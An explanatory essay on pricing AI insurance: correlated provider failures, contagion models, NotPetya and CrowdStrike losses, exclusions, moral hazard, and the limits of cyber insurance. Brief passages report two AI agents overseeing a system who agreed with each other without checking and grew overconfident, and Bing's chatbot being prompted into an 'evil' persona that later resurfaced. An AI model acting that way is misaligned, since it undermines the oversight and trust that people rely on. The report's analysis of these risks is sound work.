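The kind of model an insurer needs depends on whether failures share a cause or spread from one system to another. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* that ordinary actuarial models can handle a common cause if they include a shared risk factor. Contagion requires a model of which systems can infect which others.

### How concentrated is the market?

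The claim that three providers account for over 80% of deployments comes from Menlo Ventures' *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025). Menlo, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American decision-makers and combined their answers with its own model of the market. It estimated Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, or 88% in total.

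These are shares of companies' spending on and use of language models, not of deployments. The difference matters to an insurer because a few heavy users can account for much of the spending but hold only a few policies. Menlo attributes Anthropic's lead largely to coding, so an insurer of customer service chatbots may have a very different mix. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, a16z, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. Both surveys show a concentrated market, but they differ on which provider's failure would be the largest.

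The shares also change quickly. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that Menlo's previous survey put Anthropic at 32% in mid-2025 and the three leaders together at 77%. Some of the change may come from the different samples, but if an insurer records its customers' providers once a year, its records will often be out of date.

Many companies use more than one provider. In a panel that a16z cites, about 85% of companies had adopted OpenAI's models and about 55% Anthropic's, so at least 40% had adopted both. A second provider protects a company only if one model can take over the other's work. A company that uses one provider for coding and another for customer service is exposed to failures at both.

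### A thousand policies and one shared failure

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $3.1 million.

Now suppose that 400 of the policyholders use the same model. Once in 100 years, on average, a faulty update to that model causes an additional $1 million loss for 300 of them. This risk adds only 0.01 × $300 million = $3 million to the expected annual losses, but it raises their standard deviation almost tenfold.

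| | Independent losses only | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $10 million | $13 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $30 million |
| Average of the worst 5% of years (CVaR) | $17 million | $76 million |
| Funds needed to pay claims in all but 1 year in 200 | $19 million | $310 million |
| Premium per policy | $13,350 | $20,040 |

The premiums come from applying the earlier formula to all 1,000 policies together, with a 25% loading on expected losses and a 5% charge on the CVaR. The shared failure adds about $6,700 to each premium. Of this, $3,750 pays for the extra expected losses and their loading, and about $2,950 pays for capital.

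That charge for capital may be much too low. The faulty update happens in 1% of years, so it makes up only a fifth of the worst 5% of years, and the CVaR averages it with much milder ones. An insurer that had to hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200 would need an extra $291 million. At the same 5% charge, this would add $14,550 to each premium instead of $2,950. A large insurer could charge less, because the same capital also backs its car and home insurance.

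The 1-in-200 standard doesn't account for the size of rarer losses. If the faulty update came once in 250 years, the insurer could meet the standard with only about $21 million, even though the update would cost it $300 million.

### Why selling more policies does not help

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variance that remains no matter how many policies an insurer sells. Let q be the probability that a year has a shared failure, m₀ the average loss per policy in a year without one, and m₁ the average in a year with one. Assume that losses are independent once we know which kind of year it is.

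The variance of the average loss across N policies then has two parts. Within each kind of year, losses vary by chance. If σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of a single policy's loss in the two kinds of year, this part is

[(1 − q)σ₀² + qσ₁²] / N,

which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The other part comes from not knowing which kind of year it will be. The average is m₀ with probability 1 − q and m₁ with probability q, and a quantity that takes just two values has variance

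q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)².

N does not appear in this expression, so the total variance approaches it as N grows. In the example, q is 0.01, m₀ is $10,000 and m₁ is $310,000, so the standard deviation cannot fall below √0.0099 × $300,000 = $29,850 per policy. If the insurer sold 100,000 policies with the same mix of customers, the spread from chance would fall from about $3,100 per policy to about $300, but the spread from the shared failure would stay at $29,850.

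The limit is more sensitive to the size of the event than to its probability. Doubling the number of policies hit doubles the standard deviation, as does making the event about four times as likely. An insurer that cannot estimate how often a provider will fail can therefore still learn a lot by counting the customers who depend on that provider.

The formula also applies to the court ruling. If there is a 10% chance that the ruling raises each shop's expected loss from $20,000 to $40,000, the standard deviation per shop cannot fall below √0.09 × $20,000 = $6,000.

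A shared unknown failure rate has a similar effect on a book of policies, but insurers can learn about the rate from each year's claims. They learn very little about a 1-in-100-year event this way, because there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one.

### Losses that spread through a network

Fahrenwaldt, Weber and Weske, in *Pricing of Cyber Insurance Contracts in a Network Model* (2018), borrowed a model of contagion from the study of epidemics. Each node in the network is a company or a computer, and each link is a path along which an infection can travel. A healthy node becomes infected at the rate

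β × (number of infected neighbours),

and an infected node recovers at the rate δ, after which it can catch the infection again. Infection alone costs nothing. Attacks arrive at random times, and each one causes a loss at every node that is infected at that moment. For a policy that pays a fixed share of losses, the expected claim therefore depends on how long each node is likely to stay infected. A policy with a limit on each attack is harder to price because the insurer must also know how likely nodes are to be infected together.

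In an example from Fahrenwaldt and colleagues, 50 nodes have seven links each, and ten nodes start out infected. With an infection rate of β = 0.5 per link and a recovery rate of δ = 3.51, an infected node surrounded by healthy ones infects just under one other node on average before it recovers, so the infection slowly dies out. They kept the number of links the same and changed only their arrangement. Expected losses were 68.1 when the links were spread evenly, 61.4 when nodes formed tight clusters, and 59.9 when clusters were joined only through a central hub. Clusters slow the infection because many of an infected node's neighbours already have it.

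The best and worst shapes differ by only 12%, and the method may not be precise enough to measure that difference. An exact solution would require 2⁵⁰ − 1 equations, so Fahrenwaldt and colleagues used a series of approximations. The second most accurate approximation gave 77.8, 70.7 and 68.1. These figures rank the shapes in the same order as the best estimates, but differ from those estimates by as much as the shapes differ from each other. Awiszus and colleagues suggest simulating the infection many times instead, which avoids the approximation error.

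The speed of recovery matters far more. If the infection did not spread at all, the ten infected nodes would lose about 17 in total, so contagion roughly quadruples the expected loss. Doubling the recovery rate would bring the loss back to 17 or less. *Pricing cyber insurance for a large-scale network* (2020) similarly found, with simulated data, that the times to infection and recovery and the number of nodes infected at the start mattered much more than the number of nodes or links. An insurer with limited time for questions should probably ask first how quickly a customer can shut down its agents, and then try to map their connections.

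This advice holds less well if the infection starts at the hub. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues placed the first infections at random and note that the spread would differ if it began with the central nodes. An insurer could also treat a group of policyholders as one node. *Mean-field approximations in insurance* (2025) models epidemics this way, with each city or country as a node, and an AI insurer might do the same with all the customers of one software platform.

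Whether a recovered system can fail again depends on the fault. If a patch makes an agent permanently immune to one attack, the insurer should use a model without reinfection. But an attacker who can reword the hidden instruction will infect the same agent again.

An insurer that cannot see any of the network can use what Awiszus and colleagues call a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. If each claim directly triggers m more on average, and m is below 1, the expected total is the number of original claims divided by 1 − m. Ten original claims lead to an expected total of 20 if m is 0.5 and 100 if m is 0.9. The price is therefore very sensitive to m when m is close to 1, and insurers have little data to estimate it with.

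### Do AI systems fail together?

AI systems can reinforce one another's mistakes, or their own. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. But they agreed with each other without checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. In early 2023, users prompted Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results on social media. The chatbot then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out.

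Neither case gives an insurer an infection rate for the network model. But the Bing case suggests that recovery can be slow, because restarting the chatbot would not have removed the posts from the web.

An insurer's exposure depends largely on whether the agents belong to the same customer. If a mistake spreads through hundreds of agents at one company, the claim may be large, but the policy limit caps it. The mistake creates accumulation risk only when agents from different companies see each other's work. Trout and colleagues expect such contact to become common and warn that few researchers study how large groups of agents fail. They acknowledge that the failures seen so far have not lasted long or caused catastrophic losses.

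There is also evidence that different companies' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers.

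Claims from a shared mistake arrive together only if many clients run into the mistake at the same time. If two tax agents misread the same rare rule but their clients need that rule in different years, the insurer sees a small, steady number of claims that it can include in the expected loss. If a new tax law made every client need the rule in the same month, the claims would cluster. The insurer might then lose almost as much on policies spread evenly over several providers as on policies that all depended on a single provider.

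### What insurers paid for NotPetya and CrowdStrike

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 gives a rough idea of how much of the loss from a shared failure insurers end up paying. The malicious software entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread by itself from computer to computer, so it combined a common cause with contagion. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, which estimates losses for the insurance industry, put the insured part at more than $3 billion, with roughly 90% of it under policies that did not expressly cover cyberattacks.

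In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes had a common cause and did not spread from one computer to another. Parametrix, which models cloud outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

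Retentions and limits explain much of the low insured share in the CrowdStrike case. Cyber policies often pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, and many companies restored their most important systems quickly. An AI outage might follow the same pattern. But liability policies generally have no waiting period, and a model that gave bad advice for a week could lead to claims for years. The insured share could then be much higher.

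NotPetya is the more worrying precedent for AI insurers because most of its insured cost fell on policies whose premiums did not account for it. Most cover for AI losses today also comes from policies that neither mention those losses nor price them in. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* reports that after NotPetya, Lloyd's required insurers to state clearly whether property policies covered cyber losses.

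### Exclusions, limits and exposure tracking

Insurers currently control AI accumulation risk mainly with exclusions and low limits. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says that insurers can absorb one customer's very large AI loss but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that hits many customers. Trout, Kalinich and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures of upstream model providers for now.

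Such a broad exclusion would remove much of the cover that customers want. In the shop's fault tree, 60% of the chatbot's errors come from an outdated document and 40% from the model inventing a rule or misreading a question. If the filter misses both types equally often, excluding errors that originate in the foundation model would remove $8,000 of the $20,000 expected loss from cover, although none of that $8,000 comes from a shared failure. The shop could rarely recover the money from the model's provider, because standard contracts cap what providers owe.

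The insurer would also have to prove where each error came from. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompt on the bare foundation model, then checking the customer's instructions, training data and document searches. These checks would be expensive for a $5,000 claim. A better exclusion would apply only when the same fault affects many companies at once, because the insurer cannot afford that situation.

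Even a carefully chosen exclusion may fail in court. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who argued that their policies excluded the attack because it was an act of war by Russia. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023. An insurer that relies on an exclusion and holds no capital against the event faces a legal risk shared across all its policies.

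A lower limit for losses from a failure that hits many customers is more dependable. The insurer in the 1,000-policy example could pay up to $1 million for ordinary losses but only $250,000 for losses from such a failure. The faulty update would then cost it $75 million instead of $300 million, and the premium would fall from about $20,000 to about $15,000, but each affected customer would have to cover the other $750,000. An ordinary annual limit on each policy does not help, because a shared failure may cause only one loss per customer.

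The insurer could instead cap its total payment for any one event at $100 million and divide the money among the affected customers. If the update hit 300 customers, each would receive a third of its loss. But no customer could know in advance how much cover it had, because that would depend on how many others had the same failure.

Reinsurance transfers the loss but doesn't reduce it. If a reinsurer covers 20 insurers whose customers all use the same three model providers, it has to charge each of the 20 for the same event. Some governments might provide a backstop for the largest events.

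All of these measures work better if the insurer knows what each customer depends on. Trout and colleagues want insurers to record which model providers, cloud companies and data sources their customers rely on, and say that nobody does this systematically. If the faulty update would hit 600 policyholders rather than 300, the right premium would be about $26,800, so an insurer that guessed 300 would charge a quarter too little. Customers may not know what they depend on either, because a shop that buys a chatbot from a software company often doesn't know which model is inside, and the software company may change the model during the year.

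### Would a surcharge make AI use more diverse?

An insurer that tracks its exposure to each model can charge more to customers who depend on a dominant one. The reason to charge them more is that each one adds to what the insurer would have to pay if that model failed.

Two hypothetical insurers have 1,000 policies each. One insures customers of a single provider, and the other insures 100 customers at each of ten providers. Every provider has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs three-quarters of its customers $1 million each, and the providers fail independently. Both insurers expect to lose $17.5 million a year, including ordinary losses. But one provider's failure would cost the first insurer $750 million and the second $75 million. Under the premium formula, the first should charge about $30,200 per policy and the second about $26,600, which would justify a surcharge of $3,600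 for depending on a single provider.

Suppose a customer could avoid this surcharge by switching to a weaker model that raises the customer's chance of an ordinary $1 million loss from 1% to 1.5%. With the 25% loading, the switch would add $6,250 to the premium, which is more than the surcharge, so the customer would stay with the better model. An insurer that priced both effects correctly would push customers towards weaker models only when the benefit of diversity exceeded the cost of the extra failures.

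Charging for concentration could encourage customers to switch to a less reliable model, because insurers can measure concentration much more easily than reliability. They can easily find out which provider a customer uses, but may need years of claims to tell a 1% annual loss rate from a 1.5% rate. If an insurer charged for concentration but treated the two models as equally reliable, a customer would save $3,600 by switching, while the customer's expected losses would rise by $5,000. The incentive to switch would be much stronger if the insurer based its capital charge on the 1-in-200 standard, because the surcharge would then exceed $33,000.

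The benefit of switching may also be smaller than in this example, which assumes that providers fail independently. If the most accurate models share many errors, as Kim and colleagues found, a customer can gain real independence only by choosing a less accurate model. A surcharge of $3,600 will not influence many companies whose main product depends on having the best model.

Competition further weakens the incentive. An insurer with few customers on the dominant model has no reason to add the surcharge, so customers who pay it elsewhere will move to that insurer until its own book becomes concentrated. The total exposure stays the same but is spread over more insurers. Their reinsurers still carry it, and could pass on the cost by charging each insurer based on the share of its customers using each model.

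A discount for keeping a tested backup model would avoid most of the conflict between diversity and quality. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers already keep a backup model from another provider. The customer could use the strongest model and switch when it fails. This works well for outages, which are easy to notice. A faulty update that makes the model slightly too generous with refunds would not trigger the switch, so the insurer should also require regular checks against a fixed set of questions. It should give the discount only to customers who have shown they can switch within hours.

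## When does an insurance premium make a safety measure worth buying?

A premium discount for a safety measure, such as a backup model, changes what a company does only if it saves the company more than the measure costs. Moral hazard weakens the incentive to buy such measures. Critics who feared moral hazard once called liability insurance immoral, and the Soviet Union banned such insurance. In *On Liability and Insurance* (1982), the economist Steven Shavell worked out how insurance changes the incentive to prevent accidents. He restated the results with simple examples in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000).

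### One precaution, three policies

Shavell considers a precaution that costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 7%. It reduces expected harm by $3,000, so it is worth taking.

A firm with no insurance and enough money to pay damages will take the precaution, because it spends $1,000 to avoid $3,000 of expected damages. A firm with full cover at a flat price will not, because its insurer pays for any harm and its premium (ignoring the loading) is $10,000 with or without the precaution. But if the insurer can see the precaution and charges $7,000 to firms that take it, a fully insured firm saves $3,000 by taking it and has the same reason to be careful as the uninsured firm.

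An insurer that can't check whether a firm has taken the precaution can sell it partial cover. With $60,000 of cover, the firm would have to pay the other $40,000 of the loss itself. The precaution then saves the firm an average of 3% of $40,000, or $1,200, which is enough for the firm to take it. The insurer can therefore charge for a 7% risk of paying $60,000, or $4,200. A firm that cares only about average costs would need to bear at least $33,333 of the loss for the precaution to be worthwhile. Some firms dislike risk so much that they would rather buy more cover and take less care.

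*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) applies this reasoning to a company that sells diagnostic software. The insurer sees the company's losses but not its effort, which in this example is collecting more training data. The insurer sets a premium and a share of losses to cover, knowing that the company will then choose the effort that suits it best. In the model, some losses come from the unpredictability of AI, and no effort reduces them. Since the policy covers the same share of every loss, the company has to bear part of the unpreventable losses to keep its incentive to prevent the others.

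Under negligence law, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, but firms still want liability insurance because courts make mistakes and employees have lapses. Without these errors, in theory, no firm would buy it. If care cost $1,000, for example, a firm would take care rather than pay $10,000 to insure against its own carelessness. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that doctors carry almost complete cover, although theory predicts that they would bear part of each loss themselves. Part of her explanation is that an insurer that pays only part of a judgment has less reason to fight the case. AI companies may want nearly full cover for the same reason, and their incentive to take care would then come almost entirely from the premium.

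### The condition for buying a safeguard

The refund chatbot's filter cuts the online shop's expected loss from $200,000 to $20,000 a year. Whether the shop buys the filter depends on its insurance policy. Suppose the shop pays a share *r* of every loss itself, and the insurer charges its expected payment plus a loading of *a*, with no separate charge for tail risk.

A safeguard that cuts the expected loss by D saves the shop money in two ways. The shop's own share of losses falls by rD. The insurer's expected payment falls by (1 − r)D, but the insurer may not recognise the whole reduction. If it credits a fraction f, the premium falls by (1 − r)f(1 + a)D. A shop that cares only about average costs will buy the safeguard if its yearly cost is below

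rD + (1 − r)f(1 + a)D.

For the filter, D is $180,000. With a retention of 10% and a loading of 30%, the filter's value to the shop is $18,000 + $210,600 × f.

| Share of the reduction that the insurer credits (f) | Most the shop would pay for the filter per year |
|---|---|
| 0% (a flat price) | $18,000 |
| 39% | $100,000 |
| 58% (the confounded discount) | $140,000 |
| 77% | $180,000 |
| 100% (the correct discount) | $228,600 |

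The 58% comes from the insurer that compared raw claims data and concluded that the filter would prevent $104,000 of losses, when the correct figure is $180,000. If the filter costs $100,000, that mistake does no harm, because an f of 58% is still above the roughly 39% at which the shop buys it. If it costs $150,000, the shop buys it under the correct discount but not under the confounded one.

Competition might correct the mistake. The insurer offering the confounded discount would charge a shop with the filter about $112,000, but a competitor that had tested the filter could charge $23,400 and still earn its full loading. The discount would therefore last only while every insurer relied on the same kind of claims data.

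At a credit of 77%, which is 1/(1 + a), the insured shop has the same incentive as a solvent uninsured one. Above that, its incentive is stronger, and at full credit it would pay $200,000 for a filter that prevents $180,000 of losses. The extra spending can still be worthwhile, because fewer claims also reduce handling expenses and the capital set aside, but it is wasteful to the extent that the loading is pure profit.

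A higher retention strengthens the incentive only when f is below 77%. Under the confounded discount, the shop would have to retain about a third of its losses before the $150,000 filter became worthwhile. Lowering the retention has less effect. With no retention, the insurer would need to credit 43% of the reduction, up from 39%, to make a $100,000 filter worthwhile for the shop.

An insurer that can't inspect the filter could wait for claims to fall and then lower the premium. Suppose the first year's premium ignores the filter, the second year's premium gives credit for half of the reduction, and the shop then replaces its chatbot. The credit averages 25% over the two years, so the filter is worth only about $71,000 a year. This method works better for drivers, who may stay with the same insurer for decades, than for software that is replaced after two years.

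Shavell points out that an insurer can also check after an accident whether the policyholder took care, and refuse to pay if it broke a condition of the policy. For the chatbot, the condition might be that the filter was running, which the logs would show. Running without the filter would leave the shop effectively uninsured, with an expected loss of $200,000, compared with a total cost of $25,400 with the filter and the policy, so the filter would be worth about $175,000 to it. The insurer would need a good estimate of losses with the filter but not without it, which avoids the confounding problem. But an insurer that requires a useless measure makes all its customers pay for it.

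### Care and activity

A shop can reduce expected claims by making each conversation safer or by having fewer conversations. Economists call the precautions taken in each conversation "care" and the number of conversations "activity". Shavell's examples of activity are the miles a person drives and the amount of oil a company ships.

Without the filter, each chatbot conversation causes $1 of expected claims. Suppose half of the conversations are trivial and save the shop only 50 cents each in staff time. The shop would do better to drop them, but neither a flat premium nor one based on revenue gives it much reason to, whereas a premium of $1.17 per conversation would. With the filter, the premium would fall to about 12 cents per conversation, so the trivial conversations would be worth keeping.

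Insurers can count an AI system's conversations more easily than they can judge how well its safety filter works. Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and the industries it sells to, could therefore restrain how widely AI companies deploy their products. The argument is weaker under negligence law, where a careful company owes nothing for any harm it still causes, so its premium doesn't include the cost of that harm.

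Insurance can also increase the use of AI. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, favour insurance partly because uncertainty about AI risk keeps businesses from adopting the technology. They value an AI project at its expected return minus a penalty for variation in that return, and insurance reduces the penalty. Suppose cheap cover persuaded 100 shops with chatbots to install filters and another 1,900 shops to start using filtered chatbots. Expected claims would double from $20 million to $40 million, even though every chatbot would be safer than the original 100. This could still be a good outcome if premiums reflect all the harm, because the new users would then be shops that gain more from their chatbots than other people lose.

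### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages it would owe. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $20,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. The $1,000 precaution still prevents $3,000 of expected harm, but it saves this person only $600 (3% of $20,000), so they will probably not take it. They also have little reason to buy insurance. Full cover would cost $10,000, and $8,000 of that would pay for damages they could not have paid themselves.

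Compulsory insurance can solve both problems if the premium depends on how much care the person takes. The person must then pay for the whole risk in advance, and the precaution cuts the premium by $3,000. If the premium is flat, compulsory full cover makes things worse because it removes even the $600 incentive. Shavell shows that banning liability insurance could then lead people to take more care, though it would expose them to more risk.

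The amount of cover the law requires also matters. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells an AI agent that has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a $15,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $25,000 of expected harm but is worth only $5,000 to the start-up if it is uninsured, because it can lose no more than its assets. Now suppose the start-up must buy insurance, priced at 30% above expected claims, and the premium falls to reflect the safeguard. If the law required $10 million of cover, the safeguard would save the start-up $32,500. If it required only $1 million, the saving would be $8,250, and the start-up would not buy the safeguard.

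Trout asked whether the leading AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. He used a liability of $20 billion, which he considers about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay it and that several start-ups probably could not, though he used finances from mid-2025 and the list may have changed. To his surprise, he concluded that other problems matter more than whether developers can pay. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits how both talk about the stakes of AI.

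### Racing, shared research and overconfidence

The first of these other problems is the race between developers. Suppose an extra month of testing would prevent $10 million of expected damages, but the developer would lose $50 million in sales to its competitors. With the shop's retention and loading, even a perfectly priced policy would reward the developer with only $12.7 million for the extra testing, so it would release its model on time. Trout accepts that fair premiums alone don't change this kind of race.

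An insurer could do more by requiring the test from every developer it covers. If all of them wait a month for the test, none loses sales to the others, and the insurer doesn't care which of them sells the most. But a developer rich enough to go without insurance could refuse, which is one reason Trout wants catastrophe cover to be compulsory.

Safety research has a similar problem because competitors can copy the results. Suppose a $30 million project would cut expected losses by $10 million a year at each of five developers, for a year or so until their systems change. Together they would avoid $50 million in expected losses, but the developer that paid for the project would save at most $12.7 million. An insurer that covered all five could profitably fund the research, unless other insurers used the results to undercut it. Weil (2024) makes the same point about liability in *The limits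 of liability* and suggests prizes and public subsidies for safety research, although he otherwise wants liability at the centre of AI policy.

Premiums are better suited to correcting overconfidence. A founder who believes the chatbot is ten times safer than it is will expect the filter to prevent $18,000 of losses, and will not pay $100,000 for it. An accurate insurer would still take $210,600 off the premium. But overconfident founders are the least likely to buy insurance, which Trout gives as another argument for making it compulsory. Insurers could also be wrong about rare AI disasters, since they have no more data than the developers. Trout replies that insurers at least have a financial reason to think about such disasters, while start-ups under pressure to grow tend to ignore them.

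Trout also worries that developers will count on a government rescue, and that one company's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation. A premium can help with the first problem if the policy covers losses that taxpayers would otherwise bear. It does little about the second, because competitors generally can't sue for the sales they lose when the public stops trusting AI.

### When the user buys the policy

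The shop can install a filter, but only the developer can retrain the model behind the shop's chatbot, and the developer doesn't pay the shop's premium.

The shop's insurance can still give the developer a reason to improve its model, because the shop chooses which model to buy. Errors that originate in the model account for $8,000 of the shop's $20,000 expected loss with the filter. If the developer halved them, the shop would save $400 in retained losses and up to $4,680 in premium, so it would pay up to $5,080 more for the model. With 10,000 such customers, the developer could earn up to $50.8 million a year from the improvement. If the improvement costs $30 million a year, it is worth making if insurers lower each customer's premium by at least 56% of that $4,680. If insurers charge the same premium whatever model a customer uses, the developer can earn only $4 million a year from the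 improvement and will leave the model as it is.

Insurance premiums can give a developer a reason to buy safety measures even if its contract disclaims all liability, because customers still compare the total cost of each model and its insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that developers, users and intermediaries can divide liability efficiently by contract when they have full information. Business customers rarely have full information. Trout notes that buyers struggle to evaluate AI systems because the systems are complex, change quickly and have opaque training data. The difference between an insurer's prices for two models would give buyers some of the missing information, but they could act on it only if switching models were cheap enough.

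Contract terms do mostly block a second route. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually step into its policyholder's place and seek the money from whoever caused the loss, but it gets only the rights that the policyholder had. With the $60,000 cap from the earlier example, the insurer could recover only about 5% of the refund agent's $1.1 million loss, so the provider has little to fear from such recoveries.

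Some developers accept more liability than they have to. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that, to keep up sales, AI vendors have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses). An indemnity gives the developer a direct reason to prevent the losses it covers. The large providers' copyright indemnities give them a reason to use cleaner training data, but not to prevent wrong refunds.

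Weil and Arnold think the case for liability is strongest when AI harms third parties, because contracts can't bind them. If these victims can successfully sue the developer, the developer's own liability insurer has a reason to charge for the risk, and the incentive no longer has to reach the developer through the user.

### Insurance without liability

An insurer bases its price on claims, which can be much smaller than the harm, as with the clinic's missed cancers. Without the filter, 100 of the shop's customers lose money each year and 40 of them receive compensation. The filter would protect 90 customers, but the premium reflects only the 36 whom the insurer would have paid.

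Weil and Arnold warn that even compulsory insurance will not make companies bear the cost of harms for which they aren't liable. Suppose a new law freed the shop from liability for four-fifths of its present claims. The filter would then prevent $36,000 of claims, and it would be worth at most $45,720 to the shop even if the premium were perfectly accurate. Requiring the shop to buy insurance would not change that figure. Some harms lead to hardly any claims under existing law, and Weil's examples include AI-generated misinformation and election interference.

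First-party insurance is an exception. A company that insures its own database against a faulty coding agent bears the loss regardless of how the law assigns liability, so its insurer has a reason to reward backups and restricted permissions.

A premium based on claims can also reward measures that reduce claims without reducing harm. Suppose the shop could spend $5,000 on new terms and conditions that made compensation so hard to obtain that claims fell by 90%. Its premium would fall by as much as if it had bought the filter, but as many customers would lose money as before. Trout considers this the most serious way insurance can fail as regulation. He argues that clear and strict liability makes this failure less likely because it gives companies fewer legal ways to avoid paying for harm they cause.

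Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage they do. They reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Their objection also applies to insurance, since an insurer has to estimate the same risk to set a premium. But an insurer loses money if it sets the premium too low, which would lead it to correct the premium much sooner for refund errors than for rare disasters.

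## Have insurers made other technologies safer?

Cyber insurance, which pays for data breaches and attacks on computer systems, is the closest precedent for AI insurance because it covers software that changes quickly and that thousands of customers share. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and offer discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Insurers also renew their policies every year, so they could adapt faster than a regulator. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurers did little of this and that AI insurers will do no better.

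### Why cyber insurers rarely reward good security

Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, first discuss the lack of data. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, and other states followed. But companies had no duty to report most other incidents, including ransomware attacks. Insurers gradually built up claims records, but attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

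Insurers also struggle to tell how secure a customer is. Most rely on long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. A technical inspection might find the gap. But *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), also by Schwarcz and Wolff, describes pressure from brokers and customers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that insists on a more thorough one may lose the customer to a competitor. Most cyber insurers therefore base premiums on revenue and sector, so a company that improves its security often doesn't get a lower premium.

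Even an insurer that wanted to reward good security would have trouble deciding which safeguards to reward. Many insurers require encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, but they often lack good evidence about which of these prevents the most losses. Their claims files don't always record which safeguards a company had when it was breached.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may happen often enough to give insurers useful data, and for narrow guarantees of a model's performance.

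### Lower liability, same harm

Claims files are incomplete partly because lawyers keep information out of them. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After a cyberattack, a lawyer often hires the technical investigators, because American law can then shield their findings from people who sue the company. Outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations that the security company CrowdStrike carried out in 2020. Lawyers frequently told investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. Lawyers also routinely refused to give insurers anything in writing.

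We can't learn from interviews how many later attacks this secrecy made possible. But insurers often supply these lawyers themselves, so they are helping to destroy evidence that they need for pricing. For a single claim, this can make financial sense. Suppose a written report would add $300,000 to the expected cost of a lawsuit and save $50,000 a year by preventing later attacks on the same company. An insurer that expects to keep the customer for three years would lose $150,000 by allowing the report. Other companies could also learn from the report, but most of them are probably insured elsewhere.

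Employment insurers, which cover employers against discrimination suits, have behaved similarly. Shauhin Talesh found in 2015 that they mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did less to make workplaces fairer. Trout agrees that some insurers have behaved this way, and recommends disclosure rules as well as strict liability. Both would help with AI, where a company might otherwise delete its agents' traces early or avoid tests whose results a court could later demand. Strict liability would not completely remove the incentive to delete traces, because a trace could still prove that the agent caused the loss.

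### What loss ratios can and cannot show

Trout's main reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that cyber insurance makes money. An insurer's loss ratio is its claims divided by its premiums, and he gives 40% to 60% as the usual target. A ratio above 90% suggests that premiums were too low or claims unexpectedly high.

| Year | Loss ratio of US cyber insurance |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 32% |
| 2019 | 45% |
| 2020 | 67% |
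| 2021 | about 66% |
| 2022 | 43% for separate policies, 48% for cover within other policies |
| 2024 | 49% |
| 2025 | 53% |

The 2017 figure comes from Trout. The 2019 and 2020 figures are averages for the 20 largest insurers and come from Insurance Journal (2021). *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022* gives the figures for 2021 and 2022, using data from the rating agency AM Best. The measures differ slightly, but only the 2020 and 2021 figures are above the target range.

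Trout notes that the ratio stayed low in 2017, the year of NotPetya. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the insured cost of NotPetya fell on other kinds of policy. He also blames the pandemic for the jump in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic probably made the surge worse, but Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge began in 2019.

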